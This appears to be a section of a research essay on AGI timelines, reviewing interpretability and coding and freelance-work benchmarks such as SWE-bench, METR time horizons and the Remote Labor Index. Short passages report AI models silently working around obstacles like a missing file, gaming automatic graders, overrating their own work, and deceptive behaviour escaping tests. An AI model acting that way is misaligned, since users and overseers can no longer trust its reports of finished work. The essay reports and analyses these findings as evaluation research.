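The training rule contains nothing about grammar, anatomy or programming. Developers have to know, or guess well, how to arrange the network, what data to give it and how much to adjust it at each step. This is knowledge about learning, and it doesn't require a theory of the skill the model ends up with. In Allen's comparison, the blacksmith has to work out the jet engine for himself. Training is more like giving him a way to measure how badly any engine runs and to find which small adjustments would improve it.

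AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs, was an early success of the approach in 2012. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how researchers then looked inside it and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complicated patterns. AlexNet's developers had not written those detectors, and the explanation came after the network worked.

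Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), drew a general lesson from cases like this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then levels off. The breakthrough, he argued, comes from general methods that can use much more computing power, namely search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

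In 1997, for example, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching many moves ahead, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that relied more on computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton gave similar examples from the board game Go and computer vision.

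Sutton agreed with Allen and Greaves that the mind is complex, and even called its contents "irredeemably complex", but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that since nobody would ever finish writing those contents down, researchers should build only methods that let a machine find them for itself.

In Sutton's examples, a machine can tell whether it is improving, because a game has a winner and a transcript of speech is right or wrong. Improvement is harder to define in running a company or choosing a research question, so the lesson may not apply as well there. People also supplied ideas in these cases, not only computing power. Sutton himself mentions that vision networks have convolution built in, a method people devised for applying the same small pattern detector across the whole picture. Forecasters can infer the direction of progress from the lesson, but not when general intelligence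 will arrive, because Sutton did not say how much computation it would need.

It does undermine step 5, though. Ordinary chatbots now easily make the inference about the tightrope walker, and they learned to do so from text, without a theory of common sense from their developers. Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat that kind of inference as a sign of how much cognitive science was still missing. In 2011 a commenter under *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a LessWrong post about Allen's essay, thought that once an AI could make this inference, human-level AI would probably not be far off. It is less clear whether the commenter was right, because a system can have a lot of common sense and still be unable to do most jobs.

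### How much can researchers explain?

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that a system nobody understands is hard to correct or trust. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their subject is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

A developer who has the weights can see all of those calculations. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, point out that researchers know every step from input to output, but that the whole is too complicated to interpret. Researchers can simplify it with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on the way to a particular answer. Even these graphs can contain thousands of nodes for a short prompt. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability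 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they give satisfying insight for only about 25% of the prompts analysed. That figure is a generous measure of what researchers understood, because a satisfying explanation can still be incomplete.

Something like the complexity brake slows attempts to explain how trained networks work. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks that had learned a mathematical task, combining the elements of a group. One team explained the method the networks had found, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. The networks could already do the task before anyone tried to explain how, so the difficulty of explaining it had not slowed their training.

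Not understanding how a system works does make its faults harder to fix. In an ordinary program, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did something comparable with a language model. They split its weights into simpler parts and edited by hand the ones involved in predicting emotions. The model had 67 million weights in four layers, which is tiny by current standards. Developers mostly correct bad behaviour in much larger models by training them further and testing the result. That often works, but Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behaviour can escape the usual tests, and that the most detailed methods of examining a model's internals are impractical for the largest models.

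How much a poor understanding of intelligence affects timelines depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means a system that *can* do nearly all intellectual work, developers might build one without being able to explain it. If it has to replace people *reliably*, as in the definition 80,000 Hours uses, then poor understanding could delay it, because developers may struggle to find and remove its rarer faults. But reliability doesn't always require understanding. People relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had plenty of evidence of its effects.

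### What is left of the premise

Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware would not be enough. Researchers also had to find learning methods that could use it, and that search was irregular, as Allen and Greaves said science is. If AI systems still lack an ability that present methods cannot supply, and continual learning is the usual candidate, AGI may have to wait for a new idea whose arrival nobody can predict. That wait is unnecessary if more computing power and better training can supply the ability. Neither the study of the brain nor the success of deep learning so far settles whether they can.

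Their stronger claim, that people need a deep science of cognition before they can write the software, has held up poorly. Developers have built systems that produce fluent language, common-sense inferences and working programs without such a science. The forecast could still prove right, because 2045 is nineteen years away and human-level AI could fail to arrive by then for reasons that have little to do with the brain's complexity.

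## How reliable is AI at software engineering?

Lanier, Brooks and Parnas argued from their experience of software that people had written. Researchers can now give a coding agent hundreds of programming tasks and count its failures. Different ways of doing this have given very different impressions of how good the agents are.

### Tests on fixed tasks

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from real open-source projects. In these projects, someone reports a fault by writing an "issue", a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 of these issues that people have checked.

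According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the original fix, and writes its own change. Two sets of automatic tests then run on the result. Tests that failed before the original fix and passed afterwards show whether the agent has solved the problem, and tests that passed both before and afterwards show whether it has broken something else.

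Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. OpenAI later examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59% of them, including tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer would probably score well below 100%. Scores can also be too high, because the projects are public and a model may have seen the original fix during training.

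The key-value store that stored nothing showed that even sound tests cover only what somebody thought to test. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review code that had passed its tests to find out how much this matters.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests. Five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had written the pull requests for 95 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

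After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when the automatic tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Many of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

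METR does not treat the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. There is also no good evidence that the gap is widening. The acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

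The gap may depend on the size of the task. In August 2025, METR published a smaller review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 harder tasks. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff thought that none of it was ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. The two studies used different reviewers and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

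### Time horizons

A benchmark score stops being informative once models pass nearly every task. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced time horizons, an alternative that measures the length of the tasks a model can do. METR pays skilled programmers to do tasks and records how long they take, then has each model attempt the same tasks several times.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

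*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h*/4^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task. It does not tell anyone how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

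In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it slightly more than tripled each year. Growth then sped up. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the horizon at about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later.

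METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

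METR lists several reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score them. The people it times have never seen the code, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, while somebody who knows the project might finish much sooner. Nearly all the tasks in the original suite concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

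A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for most work. METR reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter, but it does not report 99% horizons. To measure those, it would need many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The longest tasks are the least well measured. METR's (2026) enlarged January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates too. The recent figure of about a week is therefore much rougher than the earlier figure of about 50 minutes.

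Other modelling choices also affect the results. METR (2026) calculated that capping tasks at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%. It thought another correction might lower them by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

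Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's tasks are contrived, that the people it timed are a small and biased sample, and that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He is right that a biased sample undermines any attempt to convert the results into "a week of human work". It affects comparisons between models less, since every model faces the same tasks.

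Those comparisons have their own problem, because a straight line on METR's chart does not mean that each step was equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

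### Success on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed at tasks that the company's own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were therefore still failing at more than half of the tasks in both groups when the best models had benchmark horizons of about a week.

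Success rates varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

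The investor and author Ramez Naam used these figures, and similar ones from Google DeepMind, to argue that the usual charts are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculated that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

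Some of that gap comes from differences in expertise. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer more than two and a half hours. That would still leave a three- or fourfold difference, which unclear goals and untidy code could easily explain. Naam also concludes that AI is improving much more slowly than forecasters expected. This is true of the most aggressive forecasts, but OpenAI's own success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

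Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of six models did Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of employees. METR's November update also included some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

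### Do agents make programmers faster?

An agent can be unreliable and still save time if its mistakes are quick to find and fix. Researchers can use a randomised trial to measure how long the whole job takes, including the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, and checking and fixing its work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

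The slowdown is out of date as a result, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old. Their mistake about their own speed is still relevant. They were experts working on familiar code, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anyone who relied on their impressions would have been misled, and a programmer's impression that AI is useless could be just as wrong.

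METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. By February 2026 it had estimates but no longer trusted them. Developers who had taken part in the first trial seemed to need about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. In both groups, the range of uncertainty included no effect.

METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to join the trial for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed the biggest savings. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task had taken. It decided to change the design and has been looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of the records that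 coding agents leave (METR, 2026).

Developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that it helps them, but the first trial showed that they can be wrong about this. Their employers' spending is somewhat better evidence. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

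The fact that AI now writes most of the leading companies' code is weaker evidence of reliability than either, because it does not show how often people rejected a first attempt or how long they spent reviewing the version they kept. A company could reach a very high share of AI-written code with agents that failed half the time, as long as somebody caught the failures.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a job consists of *n* steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent of each other, the agent finishes with probability *pⁿ*. It has an even chance of finishing when

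*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

At 99% success per step, that comes to about 69 steps.

| Success per step | Steps for a 50% chance of finishing | Steps for a 90% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Sceptics can use compounding errors to explain why an agent that seems excellent in a short demonstration fails on a long project. But compounding also helps explain why time horizons have grown so quickly. Cutting the error rate per step by less than one percentage point, from 1% to 0.1%, lets an agent complete jobs ten times as long.

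The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success then halves with every additional *h* of task length, much as a radioactive substance decays:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

On this model, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could therefore do tasks of only up to about 35 minutes with 99% reliability.

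However, mistakes are often not independent. An agent that misunderstands a request at the start may get everything after that wrong, however carefully it works. Agents can also fix some of their mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right, and runs tests that let it find and fix nine out of ten of its errors, its success rate per step is effectively 99.9%. Ord noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than his model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

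Tasks also differ in ways unrelated to their length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from independent slips, it would have had mixed results on nearly all the tasks. Trying again helps only on tasks with mixed results.

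OpenAI's figures do not fit a constant rate of failure either. If the rate were constant, agents that succeed at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours should succeed at about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but they succeeded at 35%. The same calculation for March predicts 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. One would expect this from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, since the long tasks that agents complete are mostly of a kind they are good at.

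Compounding errors are an obstacle, but they do not set a fixed limit on how long a project an AI agent can complete. The limit depends largely on whether the agent can find its mistakes before they do harm.

### Old flaws, rebuilt games and missing files

In late 2026, AI had some of its most impressive successes in software on problems where a correct answer is easy to recognise. One was an audit of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the security firm Calif began examining it with OpenAI's models on 30 July. The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. Calif found one within two weeks.

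When PHP ran out of memory during a request, it could leave behind half-finished data and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to take control of a website without a password. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, also using AI, found a second flaw of the same severity. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*, the flaws affected versions more than ten years old. Human programmers had left critical faults in some of the world's most widely used code for over a decade, so it would be unfair to expect perfection from AI when people don't achieve it.

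The audit is better evidence of the models' skill than of their reliability. A working attack proves that a flaw is real, and an auditor who finds one has succeeded, however many attempts failed first. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Calif relied partly on human expertise and that one of its researchers warned no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Repairing PHP took two months, and within days of releasing the repaired versions, its developers announced a related flaw in them.

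Hobbyists had a similar success with commercial video games. As 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), they were using AI to rebuild games' source code from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) says the work suits agents because they can check it automatically against the original. In the strictest version, the rebuilt code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the game. Agents can evidently keep making progress on a very long project when every mistake shows up. But the finished game is a complete specification, so nobody has to decide what to build, which Brooks considered the hardest part.

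Most software has no such original to compare it with, and its faults may take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase soon faded. Their code remained more complicated, and automatic checkers continued to find more potential problems in it. A checker's warning doesn't necessarily mean that users will notice a failure, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. But the study followed real projects over time, which a benchmark cannot do, and found the kind of accumulating mess that Lanier complained about.

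People can manage an unreliable agent more easily if it tells them what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A programmer who is told about a missing file can easily fix the problem, but an agent that silently works around it may hand over an unfinished program that looks finished. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that most of the users whose comments he collected disliked Astra 6.2. He thought it could solve extremely hard problems and was very good at producing whatever an automatic grader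 would reward, but had trouble working out what the user wanted.

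## Does skill at writing code show general intelligence?

People who expect AGI soon often point to what AI models can do with software. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes sceptically about AGI on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained in a discussion of METR's time-horizon graph that people generalise without noticing from models' performance on a very limited set of benchmark tasks to software engineering in general, and from there to everything people do. Bouchard thinks neither step is justified.

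Benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to skill at software engineering, as METR found when maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some general reasons why benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what people can do, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test. But higher scores do indicate greater skill. As benchmark scores rose during 2026, agents also succeeded at more of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them.

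Inferring general ability from skill at software engineering requires evidence from other fields, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they rated it bad at software engineering. Judging that model by its engineering would have meant underrating it in other fields. Sceptics worry about the opposite mistake, which is just as possible: overrating a model in other fields because it is good at software engineering.

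### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). People who commit it assume that all work on machine intelligence lies along one continuum with true AI at the end, so any improvement, however small, is progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

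In Dreyfus's analogy, a monkey trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree makes measurable progress, but it can't climb past the top of the tree, and getting to the moon requires a rocket. Dreyfus accepted that programs improve but denied that the same approach could lead all the way to general intelligence. He thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as systems that people had called steps towards a more general AI. Dreyfus's warning about the first-step fallacy fits Deep Blue well, because its skill at chess was no use for anything else. It fits GPT-3 less well, because developers kept the same basic method, trained much larger models, added further rounds of training and ended up with today's coding agents. In 2021 nobody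 could be sure whether GPT-3 would lead to further progress. The warning is a good reason not to assume that a method will keep working, but it doesn't show that a particular method will stop.

Mitchell describes three other fallacies, and two of them apply directly to code. One is to assume that whatever people find hard is hard for machines too. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. He explained that the senses and movement had evolved over a billion years, so people use them without noticing how complicated they are. Programming takes people years to learn, but its difficulty for people is a poor guide to how much else a machine that can program will be able to do.

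The other fallacy is to treat the name of a program or test as evidence of what it does. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believing the labels. He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" to see whether anyone could still tell that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same criticism of benchmarks. By 2021 machines had beaten people on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", but they were still far worse than people at reading in general. The "SWE" in SWE-bench stands for software engineering, but its tasks consist of repairing faults that somebody else has already found and described.

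The remaining fallacy Mitchell identifies is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that human concepts depend on the body and the emotions, and doubts that anyone can separate pure reasoning from them. If she is right, a model trained on text and code may lack something that more text can't supply.

In 2011, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that people have been putting human intelligence into machines piece by piece for centuries, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece grew very fast for a time, but intelligence in general did not. He expected specialised machines to beat a general intelligence easily in the marketplace, even if one were possible. He also thought that nearly all the data people can feed to a computer, including all of Wikipedia, is almost meaningless to it.

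Szabo had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, keep the best and vary them. To pick the best designs, a computer needs an accurate simulation of the conditions they will meet. Engineers can simulate electronic circuits well, and most of the useful inventions from this method were circuits. They can hardly simulate most of the world, so Szabo expected machines to improve a great deal where simulation was possible and much less elsewhere. With little change, his argument also applies to AI systems that write code.

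### Rewards that a computer can check

A task is verifiable if a computer can check its result. Much of programming is verifiable, because a computer can run the code and its tests in seconds. Mathematics is too, if the mathematician writes the proof in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every step.

Developers use these checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model tries the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward *r*, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In a common version of the method, the training procedure compares each reward with the average for the group, *r̄*, and adjusts the model's weights to make each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

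*r* − *r̄*.

Suppose three out of ten attempts pass. The average score is 0.3, so the procedure strengthens whatever produced the three successes, with a weight of 0.7 each, and weakens whatever produced the seven failures, with a weight of 0.3 each. If all ten attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a huge supply of tasks that the model can sometimes do. Public software projects provide many such tasks, with tests included, and developers can generate more by breaking working programs and asking the model to repair them.

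No comparable check exists for deciding what to build. A company may find out a year later that it built the wrong thing and still not know why. Rapid progress in code might therefore reflect an unusually good supply of rewards as well as growth in general ability. A sceptic who accepts every coding result can still expect slower progress where rewards are scarce.

### Adding a refund button

Suppose an online shop wants to "add a refund button". As a benchmark task, this might come with four tests. When an authorised user presses the button, the program must send the payment company exactly one refund request, for the amount the customer paid. It must then mark the order as refunded. A second press must do nothing, and only authorised users should see the button. A good coding agent would probably pass all four tests at the first attempt.

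Someone doing the whole job would first have to ask who will press the button. If customers can press it, some will abuse it. If only staff can, the shop has to decide which staff, and up to what amount. In Britain and the European Union, people who buy online can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason and get back the price and the standard delivery charge, though there are exceptions, such as goods made to order.

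A refund also changes the shop's accounts. If a coat costs £120, including £20 of value-added tax, the refund has to reverse £100 of sales and £20 of tax, possibly after the shop has filed its return for that quarter. A customer who paid £30 of the price with a gift card should probably not get £120 in cash. If a customer has already disputed the payment with the bank, the button would refund the money twice.

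The shop might not need the button. If most people who ask for refunds are complaining about late parcels, a better delivery estimate could do more good. The shop could try the button and watch its sales, but that would take months, and the button's effect would be hard to separate from everything else that changed in the meantime.

A programmer could write a test for each legal or accounting rule once somebody had identified it, but identifying the rules is part of what Brooks called the essential difficulty. The LessWrong sceptic of 2010 expected machines to fail at this task, but today's models, unlike the program the sceptic imagined, have been trained on a great deal of text about tax, consumer law and fraud. If someone asks a current model what could go wrong with refunds, its answer will include most of the problems above. It won't be able to explain why this shop's customers are unhappy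 unless someone provides that information or the model requests it.

Early evidence from office work fits this distinction. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025 that uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared work by people and models without knowing which was which. Models did well when the task came with all the files and requirements. They seemed to do worse in occupations where people build connections over time, make judgement calls that go beyond the data, or work out what a client really wants.

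Many human programmers would also leave the questions about refunds to a manager, an accountant or a lawyer. An agent that cannot answer them may still be a good programmer, but AGI would have to do those other jobs too.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on work that is mostly unlike programming. They collected 240 past projects from professionals, mainly by paying freelancers on Upwork for them. The agent gets the client's brief and the files the professional worked from, and might have to animate an advertisement, draw a floor plan, mix a soundtrack or design a product. Half of the projects had taken a person at least 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

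Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of the judges say yes. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the professionals charged for all the projects.

Bouchard complained that same month that few people had any incentive to publish a benchmark on which language models score close to zero. The Remote Labor Index was such a benchmark, but scores on it soon rose. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.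 The best score had risen about sixteenfold in just over a year.

Better models were only part of the reason for the higher scores. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave agents a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because agents tended to overrate their own work. These changes make the early and late scores harder to compare, but they also show that some of the early failures came from poor tools and a lack of checking, both of which people could fix.

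The failures have changed too. In 2025 judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, with some work having more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. By mid-2026 the faults were often harder to see. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing, but a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

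That picture also shows why this kind of work is hard to reward automatically. Each human judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, and each project needed three. At that rate, judging a million attempts would take about 570,000 hours, or 285 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The Center built an AI judge to save time and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% when people judged. It ranked the models in about the right order, but it could not operate professional software well enough to catch faults like the misshapen bathroom. A developer who used that judge's verdicts as rewards in training might well teach a model to make its work look better without fixing such faults.

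The Center also checked whether agents did worse on projects that had taken people longer, an assumption behind METR's time horizons, and found that their success rate was flat or rose slightly with the length of the project. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a game as it runs. So even if an agent can do a week of programming, that doesn't show it can do a week of some other job.

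The index leaves out some of the work that matters most to the sceptics' argument. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the effect, and ensured that every brief contained enough information to do the job. An agent could therefore score 100% without showing that it could deal with the shop's refund problem.

Other tests make the agent find the information for itself. In AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks, the agent has to piece together what it needs from thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. That standard is severe, since one missed requirement counts as a failure, but on 31 tasks no model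 met even half of the requirements. Newer models than Fable 5 have since been released. Hong and colleagues tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on Epoch's marking scheme. Scores like these suggest that a model can get most of a job right and still leave work for a person.

Models have done better at office tasks with definite answers. On a test that requires finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The difference fits the idea that checkable work improves first, but the benchmarks vary too much in difficulty and scoring to prove it.

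### Proofs, forecasts and puzzles

In October 2025, Bouchard suggested asking language models for a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, and noted that they had not yet produced one despite writing trillions of words. They have since produced many. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* credits Fable with resolving the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when one polynomial transformation can be undone by another. AGI Friday also reports that OpenAI's Astra model, then unreleased, had solved ten more major open problems. These results refute the claim that models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what they have memorised.

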